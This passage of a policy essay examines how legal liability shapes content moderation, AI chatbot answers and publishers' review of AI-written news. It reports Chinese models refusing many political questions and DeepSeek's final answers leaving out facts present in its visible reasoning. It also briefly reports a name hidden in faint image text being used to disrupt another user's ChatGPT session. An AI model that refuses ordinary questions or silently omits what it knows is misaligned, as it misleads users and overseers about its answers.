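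Court records miss most of this pressure. *Online chilling effects in England and Wales*, which reports research from 2013, notes that London's main civil courts received fewer than 200 defamation actions a year, many unrelated to journalism. Threatening letters are far more common. In a survey by the Foreign Policy Centre, 73% of investigative journalists in Europe had received legal communications about published work, according to Index on Censorship's *Slapped down*. Such a letter may lead an editor to correct a mistake or drop a sound investigation, and the survey doesn't show which happened more often. Winning in court doesn't necessarily remove the threat. In 2017, one businessman filed 19 defamation suits at once against the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia.

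British journalists no longer worry only about defamation. *Self-censorship on the rise* describes a recent study of them in which a media lawyer saw a growing range of information that counts as private. Data protection law now also influences editors' decisions about what to publish.

### What platforms did without being made to

Immunity didn't stop platforms from moderating. Jiménez Durán and colleagues note that YouTube has banned hate speech since at least 2006, Facebook since at least 2012 and Twitter since 2015. Section 230 required none of them to do so. Moderation can also benefit platforms commercially. The researchers estimate that NetzDG increased the number of people using the affected platforms by 8.1%, perhaps because some people had stayed away to avoid abuse.

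The commercial incentive to moderate is weaker than this suggests. The same researchers cite an experiment in which reducing people's exposure to toxic content lowered several measures of how much they used a platform. A company may therefore want enough moderation to attract new users, but not so much that existing ones lose interest. Facebook's refusal to switch off CNN's comments is consistent with this, because comments keep people on the site.

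The harms that platforms leave unaddressed under immunity tend to fall on one person. Kenneth Zeran wasn't an AOL subscriber, so AOL couldn't lose his business over the advertisements. In Brazil, Facebook left up a fake profile after the woman it impersonated reported it. Neither case involved enough people to threaten the company's income. These are only two cases, and nobody knows how many similar complaints the companies acted on. But a false accusation against one builder is the same kind of harm, and he can't expect a platform's commercial interests to protect him.

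### What separates care from over-removal

Four features seem to decide whether a business checks disputed content or simply removes it.

| Rule | Cost of removing lawful content | How clear the unlawful category is | Time to decide | What the business can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright notices | Low, mostly lost goodwill | Clear for a copied film, unclear for a parody | Must act promptly | Whether the works match, but rarely who owns them |
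| India's 2011 rules | Almost none | Very unclear | 36 hours | Little, since the terms had no definition |
| NetzDG | Some lost users | Fairly clear, based on existing criminal law | 24 hours for obvious cases | Often the words themselves |
| FOSTA | Lost advertisements | Unclear at the edges | No fixed period | Rarely whether a person is working freely |
| Voller | Lost comments and readers | Clear in law, but depends on facts | None before liability begins | Rarely whether an accusation is true |

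The cost of wrongful removal is probably the most important factor. Suppose 30% of the complaints a host receives are unfounded, a lawyer charges $40 to check each one, and wrongly deleting a post costs the host $50 in lost goodwill. Checking saves an average of $15 a complaint, which is less than the lawyer's fee, so a host that can't risk leaving unlawful posts up will delete everything without looking. If users could also claim $1,000 for a wrongful deletion, checking would save an average of $315 and the host would hire the lawyer. Nas recommended a penalty for wrongful removal for this reason, and Urban and colleagues wanted higher penalties for people who send false complaints.

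A penalty for wrongly deleting comments would help much less where the host can't find out the truth. A news site can recognize a threat to burn down a refugee hostel, but it can't tell from a comment whether a builder cheated a customer in 2019. If the site were liable for leaving up a false accusation and also owed the commenter $1,000 for deleting a true one, it could lose money whichever way it guessed, and would have a good reason to close the comments section.

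Clear definitions help because fewer complaints then need a judgement. Longer deadlines matter less than one might expect, judging by the Indian search engines that missed theirs and still removed everything. Extra time is useful mainly to a host that has a reason to investigate and a way to do it, such as asking the author for evidence.

Publishers have more reason to check complaints about their own articles, because removing an article wastes the money spent on it. Checking is also easier, because the editor usually has the source or knows who does. The Indian news site that deleted eight readers' comments about gambling also received a complaint from Dara about its own article on gambling. It read the article, replied that the article discussed a public issue, and kept it online. Similarly, the only one of the seven companies to reject his complaint outright was a shopping portal, which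 defended a listing for nappies that he said could harm children by causing a rash. Both complaints were easy to dismiss, so the answers show that the companies were willing to check content that earned them money, but not how well they would have judged a harder case.

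## What liability has changed in AI systems

The Indian news site that defended its article on gambling had paid for it, but a company that runs a chatbot loses almost nothing by giving up one answer. If the builder's lawyer complains that a chatbot calls the builder a fraudster, the company can find and correct the cause, but it is quicker to stop the chatbot from discussing him at all. Legal pressure could therefore easily lead companies to remove answers instead of improving them.

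Most of the documented cases went that way, but there are few of them, and companies rarely explain why they changed a product. The known cases probably understate the corrections, because journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot that breaks than one that stops making a particular mistake.

### A corrected overview

The Munich case gives the best example of an improved answer. The false text was still appearing eight days after the publishers first complained, but later searches for the same words produced a different overview. According to LG München I, it included an express warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in similar contexts. This was better for the publishers than simply removing the false text, since a customer who had heard the rumour could learn that it concerned someone else.

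It is unclear whether the complaint caused the correction. Google told the judges that a machine-learning revision had changed the text, and argued that this met its duty to check. Engineers who knew about the complaint may have adjusted the system, or an ordinary update may have changed the text anyway. The judges found that Google had not compared the overview with its sources even after the complaint, which makes an ordinary update a little more likely.

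### Names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, found that ChatGPT described him as having gone to prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue OpenAI if it did not act within 28 days. According to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024), the dispute ended in April 2023, when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT was ending conversations that mentioned his name.

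The practice became widely known in late November 2024, when Reddit users found that the name "David Mayer" also made ChatGPT show an error message and end the session. Others soon found that the names of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, the television presenter David Faber and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, did too.

The filter blocked the text before it reached the user, but it did not affect the API, the interface through which other companies build products on OpenAI's models. The model itself had therefore probably not changed, and a news site using the API might still have received the false story about Hood.

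Hood's complaint, deadline and settlement strongly link the legal threat to the block on his name. The link is weaker for the others. ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley and cited a nonexistent Washington Post article, but he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Mark Walters did sue, but ChatGPT kept processing his name. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* suggests that Scorza's block may have followed a request to delete his personal data, and nobody has a good explanation for Zittrain's. The Ars Technica reporter replied in the comments that the filter began with the Hood settlement and that OpenAI had never disputed his account, though OpenAI's silence doesn't prove much. The company said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it lifted that block in early December 2024.

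A name block is a crude remedy even for the person who complained. Turley (2024) writes in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that for more than a year, anyone who used ChatGPT to research him got an error. The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false claim that he had gone to prison, but it also kept people from learning that he had exposed the bribery. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because it included a pupil called David Mayer. One prompt engineer showed that he could interrupt somebody else's session by hiding the name in faint type inside a picture. According to Techdirt, blocking names may be the cheapest way for AI companies to avoid nuisance threats, though it doubts that the practice can last. If the builder has a common name, a block would affect many people who have never heard of him.

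### Gemma and Character.AI

Google announced late on Friday 31 October 2025 that it was removing Gemma, a model whose weights anyone can download, from AI Studio, its web tool for developers (Whitwam, 2025, *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint*). Gemma had invented a rape allegation against Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and supplied links to news articles that didn't exist. Blackburn had published a letter of complaint to Google only hours before the announcement.

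The timing makes the link fairly strong, although Google was vague about its reasons. Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) reports that the company said it never intended consumers to ask Gemma factual questions, and that developers could still use the model through the API. So Google made Gemma harder for the public to access without correcting the model's output about Blackburn.

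It is hard to tell how much of this came from fear of liability. Blackburn accused Google of defamation, and Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* points to Robby Starbuck's related lawsuit. But she had also questioned a Google representative at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing, an opportunity the builder does not have. Even with that access, she was dissatisfied. Three weeks later, the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire* (2025) announced that she had written again because Google had not responded meaningfully.

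Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, made a larger change. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked at length with one of its characters. Other families also sued. The service already displayed a notice that everything the characters said was made up, so users had both disclosure and an accuracy warning before the lawsuits. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November.

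The lawsuits were one of several pressures on Character.AI. Its announcement also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators. The Federal Trade Commission had begun an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, and two senators had introduced a bill to ban them for minors the day before the announcement. The company's response was also a withdrawal, but a better one would have been harder to find here, because Garcia's complaint was about a relationship that had developed over months, and correcting a few false sentences would not have dealt with it.

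### Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund.

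On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada employee admitted that the airline's chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The dispute still went to a hearing, and a year later, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care, and that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

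Air Canada's chatbot seemed to have gone within days of the ruling. Belanger, in *Air Canada must honor refund policy invented by airline's chatbot*, found no chatbot support on the website that Friday, but the airline did not reply when asked to confirm this. It might have been planning to replace the chatbot anyway. The $812 award was small for an airline, so if the ruling did cause the change, the worldwide publicity probably mattered more than the money.

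The Air Canada case is a poor guide to language models. An Air Canada spokesperson said the chatbot dated from before generative AI was available, according to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*. If it used prepared answers, a single correction in February 2023 could have fixed the error. A language model that writes new text for each customer is harder to correct.

Lawyers drew different lessons from the ruling. Belanger reports that some thought an accuracy warning might have protected the airline from liability, though the tribunal's reasons don't discuss one. In CTV News' *Air Canada chatbot decision a reminder of company liability*, Brent Arnold argued that a disclaimer prominent enough to avoid liability would leave customers with little reason to use the chatbot. Ira Parghi thought chatbots might have to avoid subjects that are too complicated or depend on individual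 discretion. A chatbot limited in this way would answer fewer questions, though perhaps it would drop only those it answers least reliably.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City's government kept a worse chatbot online for much longer. It launched the MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. On 29 March 2024 The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, reported that the chatbot had told employers they could take their workers' tips, shops they could refuse cash, and landlords they could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in the city, with rare exceptions for landlords.

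The page for New York City's chatbot already warned that it might produce incorrect content. The city responded with a more prominent warning, which told users to check every answer and not to treat it as legal or professional advice. When a reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems but left the chatbot running. Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called leaving it running "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU Tandon's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

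At a panel that March, the city's commissioner for small businesses, Kevin Kim, mentioned the Air Canada case and said, "That can't happen to government." He seems to have meant that the city couldn't risk losing people's trust, and he didn't claim that nobody could sue it. In practice, a waiter who lost tips because of the city's chatbot would have brought a claim against the restaurant.

The city later improved some answers and appeared to limit the questions the chatbot would accept. Visitors also had to agree to its limitations before using it. Bad publicity led to both kinds of change, without any reported lawsuit. The service ended only under a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, who in late January 2026 called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost about half a million dollars. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), his spokesperson said that a member of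 his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. The city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first report. City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) confirms the removal and notes that other AI projects in city government continued.

Air Canada's chatbot seems to have disappeared within days of a ruling against the airline, while the MyCity chatbot stayed online through almost two years of warnings. Two cases can't show that liability caused the difference. Air Canada had also done little for a year after Moffatt's complaint, until it lost the case.

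| System | Pressure | Change | Effect on answers | Link to liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's overview of the Munich publishers | Lawyers' complaint, February 2026 | New text warned against the mix-up | Better | Plausible, but Google credits a machine-learning revision |
| ChatGPT on Brian Hood | Threat to sue, 2023 | Conversations ended at his name | Fewer | Strong |
| ChatGPT on other names | Complaints, data requests or unknown | Same block, found in 2024 | Fewer | Weak |
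| Gemma | Senator's letter, October 2025 | Google removed it from AI Studio | Fewer, in one product | Mixed with political pressure |
| Character.AI | Lawsuits from 2024, then regulators | No open-ended chat for minors from November 2025 | Fewer | One cause among several |
| Air Canada | Tribunal ruling, February 2024 | Chatbot apparently gone within days | Fewer | Rests on timing |
| MyCity | Press reports from March 2024, then the budget | Warnings and repairs, then removal in February 2026 | Some better, then none | None reported |

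### China's producer responsibility

China provides the largest test, because its rules apply to every generative AI service offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 9 makes providers responsible as producers of the content their services generate, whatever the user asked for. Earlier internet rules already barred content producers from making many kinds of material, including anything that harms national unity or the honour of the state. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, adjust the model, such as by further training, and report to the authorities. This resembles publisher liability, except that the company answers mainly to the state.

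The measures are less strict about ordinary mistakes. A draft from April 2023 would have required generated content to be true and accurate, but the final version only requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy. In a case reported in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a user whom a chatbot had misinformed about a university campus. The chatbot had promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The court held that the promise didn't bind the company, that the company was liable only if it was at fault, and that it had taken reasonable care, partly by warning users about errors. A Chinese provider may therefore face more legal risk for accurately describing the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 than for misinforming a student about a university.

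Chinese models behave as one would expect under such rules. In a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

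Omissions are harder to count than refusals because the reader sees what looks like a complete answer. Peiran Qiu, Siyi Zhou and Emilio Ferrara looked for them in 2025 by giving DeepSeek's model 646 politically sensitive prompts and comparing its visible reasoning with its final answers. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was left out of the answer or changed. Omissions may mislead readers more than refusals do, because after a refusal readers at least know to look elsewhere.

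Another 2025 study, by Ali Naseh and colleagues, found that DeepSeek's R1 model refused some political questions even when people ran it on their own computers. A filter could have caused the refusals in DeepSeek's own app, but a private computer had no such filter, so the refusals had to come from the model itself. OpenAI's block on names, by contrast, never affected the company's API customers.

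These studies don't show how much of this the 2023 measures caused, since none compares the same company's models before and after them. MIT Technology Review reported in 2022 that Baidu's image generator was already rejecting prompts about Tiananmen Square, and older censorship laws are an obvious explanation. Training on already censored Chinese websites may be part of the explanation too, but it can't be all of it, because Pan and Xu found that the gap persisted in English, and R1's reasoning contained facts that its answers left out. Compulsory labels can't explain R1's refusals, because DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, eight months before the labelling rules took effect.

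The Chinese authorities seem to have anticipated that companies would make their models refuse too much. Under a technical standard from February 2024, providers should test their models on two sets of questions. A model should refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the harmless ones, which include questions about China's history, culture and political system, so a company can't pass by blocking every question about Chinese history. European and American defamation law has no such limit on refusals. But the state decides which questions count as harmless, so the standard protects the builder's customers better than it protects a historian of 1989.

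China requires disclosure in addition to this responsibility. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and machine-readable marks in the files. A user can ask for a file without the visible label, but the provider must first explain the user's own duty to label it. The provider must also keep records of the request for at least six months, which can let the authorities find out who asked for an unlabelled file if it later causes trouble.

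China's experience suggests that strict responsibility for vaguely defined content can lead companies to avoid whole subjects, especially when the regulator can shut a service down. A European court order to stop repeating one false claim about a publisher gives a company far less reason to do so.

### How legal risk reaches an answer

Some developers mention legal risk in the behavior guidelines they train their models to follow. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to weigh legal, financial and reputational harm to the company when deciding how to act, but says Anthropic's interests should otherwise get no special weight in Claude's advice.

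Neither document tells a model to refuse whenever there is a legal risk, and both warn against needless refusals. The Model Spec ranks a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a confident wrong one, so a model that is uncertain whether the builder has a conviction should not guess. This could improve answers if the model can detect when it is likely to be wrong. But nobody outside the companies can see which answers changed because of a sentence about legal harm.

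A filter is quicker than retraining and can deal with a single complaint, but it works only in the products where the company installs it. API customers, for example, still had access to the blocked names. A filter also can't easily distinguish a false sentence about the builder from a true one unless somebody specifies exactly which claim is false.

Contracts decide who pays when these measures fail. OpenAI's terms tell users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before they use or share it. If the builder won damages from the news site, the site would find it hard to recover the money from the model's developer. The lawyers in National Magazine say that if a company in Air Canada's position had used a real AI system and brought its developer into the case, the developer would probably blame the company for training the system badly. Kirsten Thompson compares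 this to an employer and a staffing agency arguing over a bad temp. Canadian courts had not decided whether the developer would owe anything to a passenger it had no contract with. Thompson expects AI developers' customers to demand better terms as they come to understand what they are buying.

Some contracts directly affect the answers AI systems give. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its Copilot products, provided they used the built-in filters. A customer who bypassed the filters to get fuller answers would lose the protection. The promise covers only copyright, so it gives customers no similar reason to check claims about people.

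Changes in insurance could make companies that deploy AI more careful or leave them uninsured. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI claims, including defamation claims, from general business policies. A shop whose chatbot called a builder a fraudster might have to pay the damages itself. It could respond by testing the chatbot, restricting it to questions about delivery times or switching it off.

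Other insurers have begun to sell cover for AI errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pays out when an AI tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment. When an insurer has to measure a tool's performance before setting a price, the deployer has a reason to improve that performance. An exclusion is a less precise incentive, and it has no effect on a shop owner who never reads the policy.

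## When liability makes a deployer check

An insurer that covers a news site's mistakes and an editor deciding whether to pay for checking both need to estimate how often mistakes happen and how much victims will claim. In the 1980s Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out when the threat of lawsuits makes a business careful enough and when rules imposed in advance work better.

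### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that the choice between liability and regulation depends on whether businesses or the authorities know more about the risk, whether a business could pay for all the harm it causes, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

In AI publishing, the knowledge condition mostly favours lawsuits. The regional news site can learn that its court reports contain more errors than its weather reports, and its editor has the press releases. A regulator who wrote one checking rule for all publishers would make some check too much and others too little. But a business can badly misjudge its own tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found legal research systems hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real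 documents before answering. Lawyers who buy such a system for its reliability probably don't expect so many errors.

A business that can't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it. Suppose the false fraud story destroys the builder's firm and costs him €500,000, but the company that owns the site has only €25,000 in the bank and no insurance. The company risks only that €25,000, so it will take about as much care as it would to avoid a loss of that size. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* covers it.

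Many publishers also escape lawsuits because suing isn't worth the trouble. If the builder lost €5,000 and a lawyer would charge him €10,000, he probably won't sue unless the site would have to pay his legal costs. Readers who believed a false story about somebody else usually have no claim.

Either liability or a labelling rule could cost less to run. Lawsuits arise only when a story does harm, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful and careless sites alike. But each lawsuit takes a lot of lawyers' and judges' time, and a regulator can find a missing label more cheaply than a court can decide whether an editor was negligent, provided the regulator can tell that AI wrote the text.

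Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), concludes that neither liability nor regulation is necessarily better and that using both is generally best. Regulators don't know enough to set exactly the right rules, and liability is too weak when businesses can avoid paying.

Shavell's argument doesn't transfer directly to labels, because he had in mind rules that make a business take precautions, and a labelling duty alone doesn't require anyone to check anything. Journalism Funders Forum's *Transparency as an Obligation* (2026) similarly notes that the EU rules that took effect in August concentrate on disclosure, labelling and enforcement instead of regulating how journalists use AI. The EU's labelling rule becomes something like a safety rule only because a publisher can avoid the label by having the text reviewed.

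### What checking is worth to the site

Suppose the news site has grown and now publishes 1,000 AI-written articles a month. Twenty contain a serious falsehood, and each falsehood does €5,000 of harm to somebody like the builder, for a monthly total of €100,000. Having editors check every article would cost €15,000 a month and catch 80% of the falsehoods. These figures are invented.

Checking is worth it for society because €15,000 of work prevents €80,000 of harm. But the site pays for the work, and most of the harm falls on other people. If victims recover only 10% of their losses, the site pays €10,000 a month in damages without checking and €2,000 with it. Checking would cost the site €15,000 to save €8,000, so it doesn't check. Checking would save the site money only if victims recovered more than 18.75% of their losses, since 18.75% of €80,000 is €15,000.

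Suppose the site also has a duty to label AI-written articles unless it reviews them and takes editorial responsibility. If readers' distrust of labelled articles would cost the site €9,000 a month in lost subscriptions and advertising, checking now saves €17,000, with €8,000 in damages avoided and €9,000 in revenue kept. That is more than the €15,000 cost of checking, though neither saving would have been enough alone. In this example the duty to disclose gives the site part of its reason to check, even though the site never shows a label.

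Under a rule like the one in New York's FAIR News Act, a checked article would probably still need its label unless someone had substantially rewritten it. Checking would then save only €8,000 again, so the site would label its articles and not check them.

The example depends heavily on how much readers mind the label. If the label costs the site less than €7,000 a month, labelling is cheaper than checking. The experiments on labels found a fairly small loss of trust, and some of it may fade as people get used to AI, so the incentive to check could weaken over time. Publishers still seem interested in avoiding the label. On 3 August 2026, the day after the duty took effect, a trade publication for people who work on search traffic presented the law as a list of exemptions (Montti, *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*).

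### Pretending to check

The site could also claim the exception without really checking its articles. Suppose it pays someone €1,000 a month to open each article, correct a comma and click "approve". At €30 an hour, that pays for two minutes an article, while a real check takes half an hour. The site would avoid losing readers to a label without preventing any errors.

| What the site does | Cost of review | Cost of label | Expected damages | Total a month |
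|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels everything, checks nothing | €0 | €9,000 | €10,000 | €19,000 |
| Checks everything, needs no label | €15,000 | €0 | €2,000 | €17,000 |
| Pretends to check, shows no label | €1,000 | €0 | €10,000 | €11,000, plus any penalty |

Pretending to check costs the site €6,000 a month less than really checking, so it will really check only if it expects the penalties for pretending to exceed €6,000 a month.

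The same comparison works for any publisher. Let *N* be the number of false articles, *h* the harm each one does, *q* the share of those articles that checking catches and *s* the share of the harm that the publisher must pay for. Let *C* be the cost of real checking, *c* the cost of pretending to check, *L* the cost of the label and *P* the expected penalty for pretending.

- Checking is worth it for society if *qNh* > *C*.
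- Damages alone make checking worthwhile for the publisher if *sqNh* > *C*.
- Checking is cheaper than labelling if *sqNh* + *L* > *C*.
- Checking is cheaper than pretending if *sqNh* + *P* > *C* − *c*.

The cost of the label, *L*, doesn't appear in the last line because the publisher avoids the label whether its review is real or not. If readers disliked labels more, publishers would have a stronger incentive to claim the exception, but not to do a real review. Only damages and penalties can provide that incentive.

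The AI Act's fines may be too low to make small publishers check. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for most companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones, according to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter XII*, a law firm's copy of the penalty rules. Pretending to check saves the site €72,000 a year. If its turnover is €2 million, the maximum fine is €60,000, so the site would still save money even if the regulator caught it and imposed the maximum every year. If its turnover is €10 million, the maximum is €300,000, and the regulator would need at least a 24% chance each year of catching the site and imposing the full fine to cancel out the saving. A regulator that treated each unlabelled article as a separate breach could threaten much larger fines.

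Regulators would also have trouble proving that a review was a sham, since the EU's Code of Practice doesn't ask publishers to record who checked each text. The builder's lawyer might do better if he can get the site's internal messages and show that "review" meant clicking a button, which would make negligence easier to prove. Suppose this raises the share of harm that victims recover from 10% to 20%. A site that pretends to check would then pay €20,000 a month in damages, for a total cost of €21,000, compared with €17,000 for real checking. Any share above 16% would make pretending more expensive than checking, even without a fine. So lawsuits could help enforce the labelling rule, although the Act itself gives the builder no claim.

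In the example, the site has to check everything or nothing, which favours the label. Suppose instead that it can check some articles, and that 200 of the 1,000 are court reports containing 15 of the 20 falsehoods. Checking only the court reports would cost €3,000 and save €6,000 in damages, so the site would do it even without a labelling duty. Checking the other 800 would cost €12,000 and save €9,200 (€2,000 in damages and €7,200 in lost readers), so the site would label those instead. This isn't ideal, since checking them would have prevented €20,000 of harm. But readers would see labels on the articles that nobody had checked, and the site would be using its knowledge of which articles are risky, the kind of knowledge that Shavell thought regulators lacked.

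The example also assumes that the site knows its own error rate, weighs costs calmly and gets an honest 80% from its editors.

### Lawyers who sign without looking

Court filings are a good place to see whether people check what they sign, because opponents look for mistakes and judges can punish the signers. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material that AI invented, usually court decisions that don't exist.

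The Decoder (2025) reported that the list contained 129 cases from 12 countries in May 2025, more than 30 of them added that month. By 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill AI (2026). That is an average of roughly 120 new cases a month.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) expected the first widely reported case, in 2023, to warn lawyers off, and later called that expectation naive. The list's growth doesn't show that punishment has no effect, because many more people were using AI in 2026 than in 2023, and judges had learned to look for invented cases. The list also includes people who represent themselves, who have no licence to lose. Without knowing how many filings involved AI, nobody can say whether the rate of mistakes has gone up or down. The list does show that many people still don't check, despite the risk of a public reprimand.

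The penalties are often small. In one case described in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a judge wrote that ignorance of AI's risks was no longer an excuse, fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of what he had asked for. Charlotin told AFP that such lawyers lose their credibility but sometimes win anyway because they were right about the law. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports that the heaviest financial penalty in the 342 American cases up to October 2025 was $31,100.

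Even a $1,000 fine ought to be enough to make lawyers check, though. A lawyer who bills $300 an hour and spends 20 minutes looking up the cases in a brief gives up $100. That is worth it if the other side or the judge would notice an invented case more than one time in ten, and opponents have every reason to notice. Most lawyers who skip the check therefore probably do so because they trust the tool or whoever prepared the draft, not because they are gambling. A bigger fine would deter them less than it would the cynical site in the example, because fines only deter people who realise they are taking a risk.

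At least one American state has responded by changing its court rules, according to UNC Law Library, so that filings must include a verification that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". Like the certificate the Fifth Circuit rejected, this repeats a duty that lawyers already had. It might still help if signing a specific statement reminds a busy lawyer to open the cases.

### Newsrooms with a review process

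In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times published a summer reading list on which 10 of the 15 books didn't exist. A freelance writer had used AI and hadn't checked the titles. The newspaper had bought the list in a supplement from another company, and the Sun-Times newsroom hadn't reviewed it. Hardly anyone could have sued over an invented novel, so liability gave the newspaper almost no reason to check. The risk to its reputation was a much better reason, but each company in the chain could assume that the previous one had checked the list.

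Wired explained in August 2025 that it had removed a supposed freelancer's article, which now appeared to be AI-generated. The magazine has fact-checkers but admitted that this article hadn't been properly fact-checked. Checks also failed at McClatchy, whose journalists apparently reviewed an article but missed its mistakes, and at the Nota sites, which published plagiarism despite promising human review. If an AI had written these texts, EU law would have required a label only where the review didn't happen.

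Outsiders noticed these mistakes, but successful reviews don't make the news, so the cases can't show how often review fails. They suggest that a written procedure is weak evidence that somebody followed it for a particular article. This matters because the Code of Practice asks publishers for the procedure.

### What accountability does to attention

Psychologists call the habit of trusting a machine over other evidence automation bias. Linda Skitka of the University of Illinois at Chicago and two colleagues had 80 students fly a simple flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported that the students with the aid did much worse than those who had only the instruments. Some missed problems the aid didn't point out, and others followed the aid when the instruments showed it was wrong. An editor might similarly approve an AI draft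 that contradicts the press release open beside it.

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick then tested whether accountability helps, in an experiment published in 2000. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of both kinds of mistake. That is encouraging for supporters of liability, but it matters what people are accountable for. An editor who has to explain every false accusation to her boss is in a similar position to these participants, but an editor judged on how many articles she approves an hour is not. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability improves performance, but notes that little research has studied accountability in people who work with automation.

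The results with professionals were weaker. In Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation Bias*, airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But the researchers only noticed this pattern afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to say they feel accountable, so it doesn't show that feeling accountable made them check more.

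A likely explanation is that pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter can't add much to that feeling, whereas a student in a laboratory has nothing at stake until somebody asks for an explanation. If so, a new legal duty would change careless publishers more than newsrooms that already take pride in checking. Both would bear the cost of proving that they check.

Better AI may make checking harder. In a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 181 recruiters assessed job applications with AI assistance. Those given the more accurate AI put in less effort and judged the applications less accurately than those given a worse one. The news site's editor finds a serious falsehood in one article out of 50. If a better model cuts this to one in 500, she could check for two weeks without finding anything and might well start skimming.

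Automation bias can change the site's choice in the worked example. If it makes the editors catch 40% of the falsehoods instead of 80%, checking still prevents €40,000 of harm for €15,000. But the site now saves only €13,000 (€4,000 in damages and €9,000 in lost readers), so it would rather use the label. Regulators can't easily tell an attentive editor from a tired one, and under the EU's exception, review by either one lets the site omit the label.

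### Editors who went to prison for a living

Germany's press law of 1874 prohibited censorship but required every newspaper to print the name of a responsible editor who lived in Germany. If an article broke the criminal law, the courts punished that editor as the perpetrator unless special circumstances ruled it out. A publisher who knowingly let the wrong person be named as editor risked a fine of up to 1,000 marks or six months in prison, according to the translation of the *Imperial Press Law* in German History in Documents and Images.

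Newspapers of the Catholic Centre Party, which was then in conflict with Bismarck's government, got round editors' liability by hiring *Sitzredakteure*, or "sitting editors". These men were editors in name only, as Stoeber (2026) explains in *Deutsche Pressegeschichte*. When a court convicted the newspaper's editor, for instance of insulting somebody, they served the sentence while the people who ran the paper carried on working.

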